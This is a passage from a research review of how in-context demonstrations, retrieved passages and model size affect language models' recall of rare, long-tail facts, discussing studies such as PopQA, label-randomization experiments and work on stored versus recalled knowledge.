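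The same figures can be regrouped by whether the paragraph contained the answer, which it did for about 42% of questions. On those, GPT-3's accuracy rose from roughly 51% to 84%. On the other 58%, where the paragraph was merely related to the question, accuracy fell by about half, from about 22% to 10%. Demonstrations that lack the answer are also merely related text, but they may do less damage because nothing in the prompt suggests they contain it.

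Mallen and colleagues used this pattern to design adaptive retrieval. The system looks up the subject's popularity and retrieves a paragraph only if that popularity is below a threshold. They used a separate set of questions to choose the best threshold for each relationship, since a model may correctly name the countries of obscure places but not the directors of obscure films. The best version used Contriever's paragraphs for less popular subjects and GenRead, a method in which the model writes its own background text before answering, for the rest. It reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best system that used the same method for every question. Adaptive retrieval also halved the cost of using GPT-3. Smaller models gained much less, because they could answer so few questions unaided that the system retrieved a paragraph for nearly every one.

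GenRead prompts a model to write related text, so it can only draw on what the model has already stored. In 2022, it raised GPT-3's overall accuracy noticeably but left it low on unpopular subjects, where a paragraph from an outside source helped more. GPT-3 may never have stored most of those facts, or the text it wrote about obscure subjects may have been too inaccurate to help.

### Model size and the tail

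The two 2022 papers differ on how much larger models would help. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on rare Natural Questions (those with fewer than 100 relevant documents) rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in model size. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of size had an R² of 0.98. Mallen and colleagues found that almost all the benefit of size was on questions about popular subjects, with nearly no improvement on the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions. On those, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion weights answered 15% and 16% correctly, and GPT-3 answered 19%.

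Both results offer little hope of solving the problem with size alone. If BLOOM's trend continued, a model would need about 10¹⁸ weights to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained for the task, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. The introduction to the same paper gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵. The dispute is over whether accuracy on rare facts improves slowly with size or hardly at all.

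Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. People typed the Natural Questions into a search engine, so even the rare ones are about something somebody wanted to know, while PopQA samples a database and reaches much more obscure subjects. The prompts also differed because Mallen and colleagues, to save money, gave GPT-3 no demonstrations, while the GPT-Neo models had 15. This may have narrowed the gap between the models. It also makes GPT-Neo's 15% and 16% further examples of weak performance on rare facts despite demonstrations.

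A single curve could produce both patterns. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references adds terms for model size and frequency, then passes the sum through an S-shaped function. If a tenfold larger model adds 1 to the sum, a moderately rare fact might go from −0.5 to 0.5, which raises its score from 38% to 62%. A very rare fact might go from −4 to −3, which raises its score only from 2% to 5%. Scores on very rare facts would look flat until models were large enough to reach the steep part of the curve, so a straight line drawn through the early results would overestimate the size required. Smith and colleagues studied a different task, so this is only a possible explanation.

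Later measurements support parts of both papers. Gottesman and colleagues compared models with 170 million to a billion weights, all trained on the same text. The larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 chunks, but size made little difference for rarer facts. The benefit of size is easier to see among larger models. Across ten open models, Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, found a correlation of 0.81 between the logarithm of a model's size and its score for factual knowledge. Size did not fully determine the score, since Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion weights, scored below a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion.

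*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a relationship. A model can infer that a company was probably founded between 1500 and 2025, but identifying the correct year among those roughly 500 takes about 9 bits of information. Those bits can't be compressed further, so storing each fact of this kind uses some of the model's capacity.

Calderon and colleagues found that increasing a model's size improves its storage of facts more than its recall of them. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. As the models grew, facts that were stored but could not be recalled made up a larger share of the errors. The 27-billion-weight model had stored but could not recall 40% of all the facts when it answered without reasoning first. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and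 Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. None of these models has close to 10¹⁸ weights. The forecast from BLOOM's line assumed that only size would change, but training methods and data have also improved since then.

### Rare facts in current models

Rare facts are still harder for recent models, though the gap depends on how the models are asked. Giordano and Razniewski ask a model to list every fact it can about a subject, rather than answer fixed questions, and compare the list with facts drawn from Wikipedia and other websites. They measure recall as the share of those reference facts that the list covers. In a June 2026 experiment, they divided subjects into three groups by the number of Wikidata statements about them and tested 200 subjects from each group.

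| Statements about the subject | Share of all subjects | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 62% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 7.5% |
| 20–49 | 33% | 28.5% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 38.7% | 36.2% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4's coverage was over 50% higher for the best-documented subjects than for the least documented. In every group, the reference texts supported 75–79% of the facts it listed. For obscure subjects, it mostly left facts out rather than making more up.

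The prompt may have encouraged this, since it said that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones perhaps 5 or 10. In another experiment, changing these numbers raised GPT-5.4's recall from 20.7% to 27.4%, a larger difference than that between the first two groups in the table. The study also excluded subjects with short Wikipedia articles or fewer than ten Wikidata statements, so even its least popular subjects are much better documented than the most obscure ones.

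Retrieved passages remain useful for rare facts, but they don't always help most with those facts. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided PopQA by subject frequency and measured exact match with several retrievers, including their own, also called RPDR, which they trained for rare subjects. The language models they tested are old, but few other studies report results in this form.

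| Model and source of passages | Long-tail (10–100) | Infrequent (100–10,000) | Frequent (over 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no passages | 11.3% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-J, BM25 | 24.9% | 19.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-J, Contriever | 19.2% | 24.7% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J, RPDR | 30.2% | 29.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5, no passages | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3.5, BM25 | 30.5% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-3.5, Contriever | 29.7% | 41.5% | 52.7% |
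| GPT-3.5, RPDR | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.1% |

All three retrievers helped GPT-3.5 most with rare subjects. RPDR's passages raised its accuracy by 18.7 points on rare subjects and 1.8 points on frequent ones. These net gains equal 24% of the model's errors on rare subjects and only 4% of its errors on frequent ones, so the difference isn't just due to having more room to improve on rare subjects. BM25 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on every group except the rarest.

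GPT-J, by contrast, gained 7.9 points from Contriever's passages on rare subjects and 20.9 on frequent ones. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, could answer few questions on its own even about famous subjects, so it had more to gain from passages about them, and Contriever is better at finding those passages. Retrieval helps most on rare facts when the model can already answer questions about common ones and the retriever can find the rare ones. If the same holds for demonstrations, a result from a model as strong as GPT-4 may not carry over to a weak one. Zhang and colleagues prompted their models with 15 demonstrations, and the low scores without passages again suggest that ordinary demonstrations leave most long-tail questions unanswered.

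Current models also differ in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 questions in six fields, written by a language model from academic and industry sources. A model loses marks for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%. The questions are not sorted by rarity, so this score doesn't show how many of the questions it did not answer correctly were about long-tail facts.

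The firm also reports how often a model guesses wrongly, as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the September listing, at 1%, which suggests that a model does not need to know much to avoid guessing.

A model's caution complicates any test of demonstrations. Exact match gives no credit for "I don't know", so a cautious model can fail a question even if it has a good idea of the answer. Giordano and Razniewski found that GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which they interpreted as deliberate caution rather than a lack of knowledge. When asked about 100 subjects that don't exist, the same model invented facts about 22 of them, while Llama 4 Scout did so for 91.

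Demonstrations usually pair every question with an answer, which may make a cautious model more likely to answer too. If it had declined 100 questions and now guessed 10 of them correctly, accuracy on those "hard" questions would rise by 10 points without any improvement in recall. The rise would be larger for a model that often declines to answer than for one that guesses anyway. A study could check for this by using a zero-shot prompt that tells the model to answer every question.

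### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Demonstrations that don't contain the answer can improve a guess, but they can help the model recall a fact only if it has stored that fact. Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemini-3-Pro give a rough idea of the number of such facts. Multiplying the share of facts the model had stored by the share of those it could recall directly gives the following breakdown of every 100 facts.

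| Wikipedia pages | Not stored | Stored but not directly recalled | Stored and directly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-viewed fifth | 5.5 | 34.7 | 59.8 |
| Most-viewed fifth | 0.5 | 15.3 | 84.2 |

The middle column gives an upper limit on how much answer-free demonstrations can help, and that limit is more than twice as high for rare facts. This could explain why demonstrations help most with long-tail questions even when they supply no facts. The column probably overstates the limit, because some facts that failed the strict four-question recall test would pass a single-question test.

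Older and smaller models would have had much less room to improve with demonstrations. If a model has never stored most rare facts, as with the smallest Gemma 3, there is little for demonstrations to help it recall. This fits the weak results on rare facts in 2022, when prompts already contained 4 or 15 demonstrations, but those demonstrations were also not chosen for their similarity to the question.

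Calderon and colleagues' test for storage provides evidence that text without the answer can help. The model first reads article text, typically about 100 words, that does not contain the answer. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 then produced nearly all the facts, including many they could not recall from the question alone, even though the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess from the preceding text. But that text is about the same subject as the question, and the model may have seen it in training, whereas a solved question about another engineer's birthplace has neither advantage.

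Multiple-choice questions are another way to detect stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could supply the later-mentioned half of a stored fact 82.9% of the time, but the earlier half only 74% of the time. For instance, it might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For nearly all models, the reversed questions were no harder when there were four options to choose from. This suggests that the models had stored the link in both directions but had trouble producing it in one. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) adds a caution about such tests, since a clear description can be enough for a model to pick the right word from four even if it never stored that word.

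Reasoning before answering also helps models more with facts they have stored than with facts they have not. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly. For facts that the model had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. If reasoning mainly produced lucky guesses, it should have helped about equally with both kinds of facts.

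In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with simple factual questions. They extracted the facts mentioned in Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning and removed any that merely repeated the question, gave the correct answer, or gave the answer the model was about to produce. When they added only this short list of facts to the prompt and switched reasoning off, the model regained most of the benefit of reasoning. The related facts had made the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to the way one idea brings related ones to mind in people.

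This experiment is the closest evidence that retrieved demonstrations might aid recall, because demonstrations also put related facts in front of the model. However, the facts in the experiment were more closely related to the question than most demonstrations are. The model had chosen them itself while working on that question, and some would have concerned the same person or event. The filter also left in mentions of the answer that did not link it to the question. If "Kragerø" appeared in the list for another reason, the model could have picked it from there.

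Related facts explained only part of the gain. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on a set of difficult factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on an easier one. The meaningless words gave the model more steps to process the question. Demonstrations are unlikely to help in this way because they come before the question, and a model that reads from left to right can't process a question it hasn't reached.

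Demonstrations might also help by showing which stored fact the prompt is asking for. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then stops after Marie Curie. The pairs show that the missing word is a country, and the model has to recall the right country from its weights. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies the same ability in prompts that never name the attribute. This kind of help could matter for a dataset like T-REx, which has terse labels, but it should matter less when the question already asks in which town someone was born.

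Even a clear question may not match the form in which a model learned to produce a fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, report that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may give Y after "The capital of X is" but fail after "The capital of X is:". A model they trained on facts in five forms was better prepared than one trained only on plain statements to retrieve new facts in different forms. They could also make a model produce a fact it had learned, or prevent it from doing so, by changing its internal state just before the answer. A demonstration changes that state too, though Jang and colleagues changed it directly, not through examples. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rephrasing in much larger models, so sensitivity to a colon may mainly affect small ones.

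Examples can also interfere with a model's recall of stored knowledge. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on problems that require a scientific formula. On the economics problems, accuracy fell from 88.3% with no examples to 72.7% with ten input-output pairs. Results in other subjects were mixed. With ten fully worked solutions to different economics problems, accuracy on the economics problems was still only 77.5%. It reached 99.7% with ten worked solutions to the same kind of problem, but those solutions contained the formula, so the model didn't have to recall it.

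## Experiments that alter the labels, inputs and format of demonstrations

Even random demonstrations corrected many of GPT-4's answers to hard questions, so part of the benefit can't depend on similarity. Yu and colleagues suggested this part might come from the label space, the input distribution and the sequence format. That list comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which changed one feature of the demonstrations at a time and measured how far the scores fell.

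### One feature at a time

Min and colleagues count 12 models because they used each of six language models with two scoring methods. The language models range from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. One of them, MetaICL, is a copy of GPT-2 Large with extra training on prompts that contain demonstrations. Of the 26 datasets, 16 were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and 10 were multiple-choice. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data. To save computing time, the researchers ran the two largest models on only six datasets and tested most of the alterations on nine.

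The table shows, under each alteration, one demonstration from a dataset for classifying financial news sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The last column gives the results across datasets.

| Version | Demonstration | Features that remain | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." neutral | All | Baseline |
| Random label | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." negative | Label space, input distribution, sequence format | 0–5 points below correct labels |
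| Unrelated input | "Many accompanying marketing claims of cannabis products are often well-meaning." negative | Label space, sequence format | 3–16 points below random labels, with one exception |
| Random English word | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." wave | Input distribution, sequence format | 5–16 points below random labels with direct scoring, 0–2 with channel scoring |
| Input only | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." | Input distribution | Close to or below no demonstrations |
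| Label only | neutral | Label space | Close to or below no demonstrations |

Direct and channel scoring are two ways of turning a model's probabilities into a choice of label. With x as the test input and y as a possible label, the researchers choose the y that gives the highest value of

direct: P(y | demonstrations, x)

channel: P(x | demonstrations, y)

Direct scoring compares how probable "positive", "neutral" and "negative" are after the test sentence. Channel scoring puts the label first in every pair and compares how probable the test sentence is after each label. A channel model never has to produce a label, which would explain why its performance drops so little when the demonstrations contain the wrong words. Channel scoring also needs a short list of possible answers, which open factual questions don't have, so the direct results are the better guide to them.

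Random labels lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions. This surprised many researchers, because ordinary machine learning depends on correct labels. When there are only two possible labels, random ones are right half the time. But even when Min and colleagues made every label wrong, three of the four combinations of model and task they examined kept at least 92% of the gain from demonstrations. The exception was GPT-J on classification, which lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

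They suggest that the models had already learned during training to associate good news with words like "positive", so the demonstrations only had to show which task to perform and which words to use. This would also explain why scores barely rose after the first eight demonstrations. A model can pick up the labels and layout from a few examples but would need many more to learn a new rule.

The label-space result for multiple-choice questions is the most relevant to factual questions. Each multiple-choice question has its own options instead of a fixed set of labels, but random English words lowered the scores of direct models here too. Min and colleagues suspect that the right answers in a dataset still have something in common. In one set of school science questions, for instance, they tend to be objects such as bolts or screws.

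The sequence format mattered mainly because it let models use the other features. When Min and colleagues paired unrelated sentences with random labels from the right set, MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95% of the gain from demonstrations on classification and 82% on multiple-choice questions. A list of the same labels without sentences did much worse. In another variant, every demonstration repeated the test input and paired it with a random label. This variant did worse than most of the others, even though its demonstrations were as similar to the test input as possible. The researchers think the model treated the repeated text as a separator between examples.

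### When correct labels matter

Averages can hide large differences between datasets. Min and colleagues themselves found that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on the financial news sentences. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2022) found a far larger effect on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by about 80 points between entirely correct and entirely incorrect labels.

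They measured the effect on 17 classification datasets by fitting a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · s

Here s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, and β₁ is the number of points gained per extra percentage point of correct labels. In their own setup β₁ averaged 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong would lower performance by about 31 points. On a two-label task, half of random labels are wrong on average, so the line predicts a loss of about 15 points, several times the average loss that Min and colleagues reported.

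Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scoring method. Kim and colleagues mostly used direct scoring, and they found that channel scoring makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. They also found that models were least sensitive on tasks they could hardly do. If a model is close to guessing when the demonstrations are labeled correctly, wrong labels can't lower its accuracy much. Min and colleagues note that several of their direct models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, which would have reduced the average accuracy loss they measured.

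To allow for this, Kim and colleagues calculated the share of the gain from demonstrations that depends on correct labels:

share = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no demonstrations)

If a model scores 40% with no demonstrations, 55% with random labels and 70% with correct ones, half of the improvement from demonstrations depends on correct labels. This share varied widely between datasets. Some of the variation arises because some datasets are unbalanced. In a hate speech dataset where most comments are harmless, for example, random labels also give the model a false idea of how common hate speech is. Balancing the labels in the demonstrations reduced the model's sensitivity to incorrect labels but did not remove it.

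Model size also affects how closely a model follows the labels in its demonstrations. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped these labels, marking positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but kept the correct labels for the test questions. A model that ignores the demonstrations' labels should keep its usual accuracy, while one that follows them should fall below 50%. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the swapped labels over what it had learned in training.

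Training a model to follow instructions can weaken this effect. With all labels swapped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Such training doesn't always prevent the effect, though, since text-davinci-002 had also received it and still showed the effect.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues separate two abilities that could produce these results. Task recognition is identifying from the demonstrations which familiar task to perform, and task learning is picking up a new rule from the input-label pairs. They measured recognition with random labels, so that the pairs contained no rule to learn. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, which the model could interpret only by using the pairs.

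Across 16 classification datasets, recognition stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the researchers added demonstrations. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Learning improved with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models with at most 13 billion weights, so they saw mainly recognition.

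Later tests of open models also show that labels have some influence. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that swapping labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), GPT-J's tendency to give the swapped label had doubled after 40 false demonstrations.

Factual questions, though, usually involve no new rule to learn. A model can learn from a few labelled reviews how to label the next one, but it can't work out where Oskar Brennholt was born from the fact that Nils Aaker came from Larvik. Demonstrations about other people can therefore help a model recognise the task, but task learning can't provide the missing birthplace.

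### Valid answers and better choices

A demonstration can raise a score by making a model's answers valid or by helping it choose between valid answers. Long, Wu and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024). They gave five demonstrations to four instruction-trained models, including ChatGPT, on nine classification datasets, and compared each answer with the one the model gave without demonstrations.

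They sorted the answers into three kinds. An answer outside the label space names a category that doesn't exist, such as "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative. An answer in the wrong format has the right meaning but wording that the marking script doesn't recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "not entailment". The rest are valid. If demonstrations turn an invalid answer into a correct one, the gain counts towards label space or format. Only changes between valid answers count towards what Long and colleagues call discrimination:

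discrimination = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / all questions

With random demonstrations, most of the improvement came from showing models the possible labels and the answer format. The effect on their ability to choose the correct label was unstable. Many answers changed from wrong to right, but a similar number changed from right to wrong, and on every dataset at least one model became worse at choosing the correct label.

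This method probably counts some lucky guesses as gains from the label space. If a model gives 30 invalid answers to questions with two options, and demonstrations make all of them valid, it would get about 15 right just by guessing. Those 15 correct answers would count as a label-space gain even though the model had learned nothing about the individual questions.

Long and colleagues then listed the permitted labels in the instructions, without any demonstrations. For most of the models, this worked about as well as demonstrations, and adding random demonstrations to the instructions made little further difference. A test of whether demonstrations do more than specify the permitted labels should therefore compare them with a prompt that already lists those labels.

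Using retrieved demonstrations instead of random ones hardly changed the share of valid answers but greatly improved discrimination. This seems to be because similar texts tend to have the same label and the models followed the labels they saw. The models did worse with similar examples retrieved only from the wrong categories than with random examples. This explanation also fits GPT-4's large gains from similar examples on hate speech and climate tweets, and it doesn't require any improvement in recall. A factual question can benefit in the same way only if the retrieved examples happen to share its answer.

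### Demonstrations in newer models

Newer models follow instructions better, so they should need less help with the form of an answer. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested this on two multilingual reading-comprehension datasets, scoring answers by their word overlap with the reference answers. They replaced the answers in the four demonstrations with random ones in some prompts, and added instructions for formatting the answer in some.

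| Questions put to GPT-4 | Prompt | Correct demonstrations | Random answers in demonstrations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | Original | 73.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 |
| XQuAD | With formatting instructions | 79.3 | 79.8 | −0.5 |
| TyDiQA | Original | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 |
| TyDiQA | With formatting instructions | 78.3 | 77.6 | 0.7 |

Once the prompt explained the format, GPT-4 did equally well with true and false demonstrations. It scored higher with formatting instructions and no demonstrations than with the original prompt and four demonstrations. Llama 2-Chat, a weaker model, still lost 4 to 5 points from false answers even with the instructions. The base version of Llama 2, which was trained only to continue text, lost 27 to 29 points from false answers with its standard prompt. The prompts for all the models included the relevant passage, so these results concern reading rather than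 recall.

In that study, replacing random demonstrations with the most similar ones also had mixed results for GPT-4, raising its score by 1.9 points on TyDiQA and lowering it by 0.8 points on XQuAD.

Demonstrations can now make some models worse at reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing retrieved examples that included written-out reasoning. For strong models, the retrieved examples usually gave similar or lower accuracy, and the paper concludes that they mainly align the output format. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), human-written examples from a set of school maths problems lowered the accuracy of two models trained for reasoning. Mathstral reached at most 74.1% with the examples and 83.8% without them, and a Qwen model reached at most 83.4% with them and 88.6% without. Both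 models had presumably learned their own way of solving such problems, and the short human solutions may have led them to depart from it.

Base models still depend on demonstrations. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, found that neither random nor retrieved demonstrations helped instruction-trained models much, while some base models gained more than 10 points. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a technical report from November 2026, states that longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on maths problems. On harder problems, the model's developers dropped the examples because they could limit how long a model reasoned.

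Demonstrations can still help a capable model when the set of labels is large and unfamiliar. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from a dataset of customer requests sorted into 151 categories. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. At least some of the rise came from the models giving fewer answers outside the 151 categories.

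Tasks involving maths problems, images and customer requests require little recall of obscure facts. A model that no longer needs demonstrations to format its working might still need help recalling a birthplace. The results give good reason to doubt that current models would gain as much as GPT-4 did in 2024, especially on datasets with odd formats, but they don't establish what would happen on long-tail questions.

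### Open factual questions

Min and colleagues tested only questions with a small set of possible answers, but suspected that correct answers in the demonstrations might be unnecessary for open questions too. Experiments by Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, suggest that correct answers do matter for open questions.

The researchers ran 31 models on 2,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, with up to ten random demonstrations and no passage to read. Half the questions concern subjects in the most-viewed quarter of Wikipedia pages in their field, and the other half concern subjects in the least-viewed quarter. The researchers scored each answer by exact match and by a looser measure, whether a correct answer appears anywhere in the response. A gain on the looser measure means that the model named the right answer more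 often, while a gain in exact match alone probably comes from shorter or better-worded answers.

| Model | Exact match, no demonstrations | Exact match, ten | Gain | Looser measure, no demonstrations | Looser measure, ten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 65.9% | +7.3 | 64.7% | 69.2% | +4.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 49.8% | 53.6% | +3.8 | 52.6% | 56.4% | +3.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 35.3% | 52.5% | +17.2 | 49.2% | 54.1% | +4.9 |
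| MPT-7B | 3.5% | 30.5% | +27.0 | 30.4% | 31.6% | +1.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 26.6% | 42.3% | +15.7 | 30.9% | 43.8% | +12.9 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 22.0% | 40.0% | +18.0 | 40.3% | 41.9% | +1.6 |

Almost all of MPT-7B's gain came from wording, since it had already been giving the right answer inside longer responses. But over half of GPT-4's gain remains on the looser measure, so random demonstrations somehow led it to name the right answer more often, although they contained nothing about the subject. The looser measure may understate this effect, because a long zero-shot response has more chances to mention the answer.

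The two Falcon models suggest one way this can happen. On the looser measure, a single demonstration raised the base model from 30.9% to 40.5%, level with the instruction-trained version without demonstrations. The base model evidently had the facts but often failed to treat the prompt as a question to answer, and one example fixed that much as instruction training had. Mistral-7B does not fit this account, because its base version rose from 29% to 43% with demonstrations while its instruction-trained version stayed near 30% with or without them.

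Yuan and colleagues then replaced the answers in the ten demonstrations with false ones of the same kind. For example, they changed the answer to a question about which military branch a man served in from "Royal Navy" to "United States Marine Corps". The questions and the sequence format stayed the same, but LLaMA-65B's exact-match score fell from 52.5% to 29.5%, below its score with no demonstrations. Falcon-180B's fell from 53.5% to 37.1%.

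These losses are much larger than the 0 to 5 points in the earlier experiments. One reason is that a random label is often correct, whereas a random name almost never is. The models' knowledge also seems to matter. Yuan and colleagues traced the damage to false answers that contradicted facts the model had learned, and more of these answers did more damage. Perhaps they signalled that the task was to give plausible but untrue answers. If so, true answers signal that the task is to be accurate, at least when the model can recognise them as true, and a false answer about a person the model has learned nothing about would do less harm.

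Their results don't show whether demonstrations help more with rare facts, because the experiments compare popular and obscure subjects only with ten demonstrations in the prompt. Models still did much worse on obscure subjects, as in the 2022 studies.

### A label space of names and dates

In classification, knowing the label space usually leaves a model with few answers to choose from. If the only options are "positive" and "negative", a random guess is right half the time. When the answer is a name or a date, knowing the label space narrows the type of answer but still leaves many possibilities.

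Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits of information. If the demonstrations concern engineers born in the nineteenth century, the model might narrow the range to 100 years, but a random guess within that range would still be right only 1% of the time. The demonstrations have supplied a little over two bits, and the remaining 6.6 or so have to come from the model's weights.

Narrowing the type can still correct an answer when the model has partly memorized the fact. Suppose the question is simply "Where was Oskar Brennholt born?" and a model assigns the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

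| Possible answer | No demonstrations | Demonstrations that show a town is wanted | Demonstrations that also make large cities half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35% | – | – |
| Oslo | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| Kragerø | 20% | 36% | 53% |
| Bergen | 10% | 18% | 13% |
| Scandinavia | 10% | – | – |

Without demonstrations, the model outputs "Norway", which is true but doesn't match the reference. Demonstrations with towns as answers rule out countries and regions but don't change the ranking of the towns, so the model outputs "Oslo", which is wrong. Retrieved demonstrations about harbour builders from Larvik and Arendal might also raise the probability of small coastal towns, which would make Kragerø the top answer.

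The result in the last column depends on Kragerø already having a probability of 20%. If the model had stored nothing about Brennholt, Kragerø would be one of hundreds of towns with tiny probabilities, and the same adjustment would not bring it to the top. For a famous person, the right town would already be by far the most likely answer. The label space should therefore help most with facts that a model has stored weakly, which are often rarer ones. In such cases it is hard to separate showing the form of the answer from helping the model recall it, because the fact comes from the model's memory and the examples only rule out other answers.

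Min and colleagues expected a similar limit, writing in a reply to reviewers that randomly labelled demonstrations were very unlikely to work where the training text rarely connected inputs with their labels. Long-tail facts are an extreme case, since only a handful of documents may connect the person with the town.

### Demonstrations the model knows or doesn't know

If demonstrations work by prompting a model to recall what it learned in training, demonstrations with answers it never learned might encourage it to guess instead. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, using Llama 2 (13 billion weights) and GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions that have several correct answers each.

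They first had each model answer the candidate demonstrations. A demonstration counted as known if the model gave the complete set of answers, half known if it scored about 0.5, and unknown if it gave no correct answer. They then used five demonstrations of one kind for every test question and averaged the results over several such sets. To control for similarity, they chose only examples about as similar to the rest of the pool as average. The scores, from 0 to 100, combine the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers that it gave.

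| Dataset and model | Random | Unknown | Half known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI, Llama 2 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

The half-known examples did best in every row, and Lee and colleagues suggest that these examples encourage a model both to use what it knows and to make educated guesses. But the gap between the best and worst columns was at most 1.6 points. Known examples did better than unknown ones in four rows and worse in two. If familiar demonstrations strongly improved recall, the difference should be clearer.

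Lee and colleagues found a more consistent trend in a second experiment with Llama 2. They kept the retrieved questions the same and changed only which correct answer each demonstration gave. For a question about who has been president of the United States, they could show a famous president or an obscure one. The model did better when the demonstrations contained the answers it found most probable. This might be because familiar answers aid recall. It might also be a label-space effect, since seeing obscure answers could lead the model to give obscure answers too, and it would get more of those wrong.

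### How much of the hard-question gain this explains

On hard questions, random demonstrations gave GPT-4 nearly two thirds of the improvement that BM25 demonstrations did. Label space, input distribution and sequence format can plausibly explain most of the improvement from random demonstrations, because random examples offer little else apart from a sign that the answers should be true. Some of the improvement will be better wording and some will be luck, but Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4 also gave some right answers it would not otherwise have given.

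This part of the gain need not be specific to rare facts, because an answer about a well-known fact can also fail exact match because of its wording.

The extra gain from similar demonstrations is harder to explain. On hate speech and climate tweets, GPT-4 probably followed the labels of similar texts, and on T-REx the retrieved examples may have given it a more specific label space than random ones did. The gain on Natural Questions could come from a narrower range of plausible answers, better recall, or demonstrations that contain the answer.

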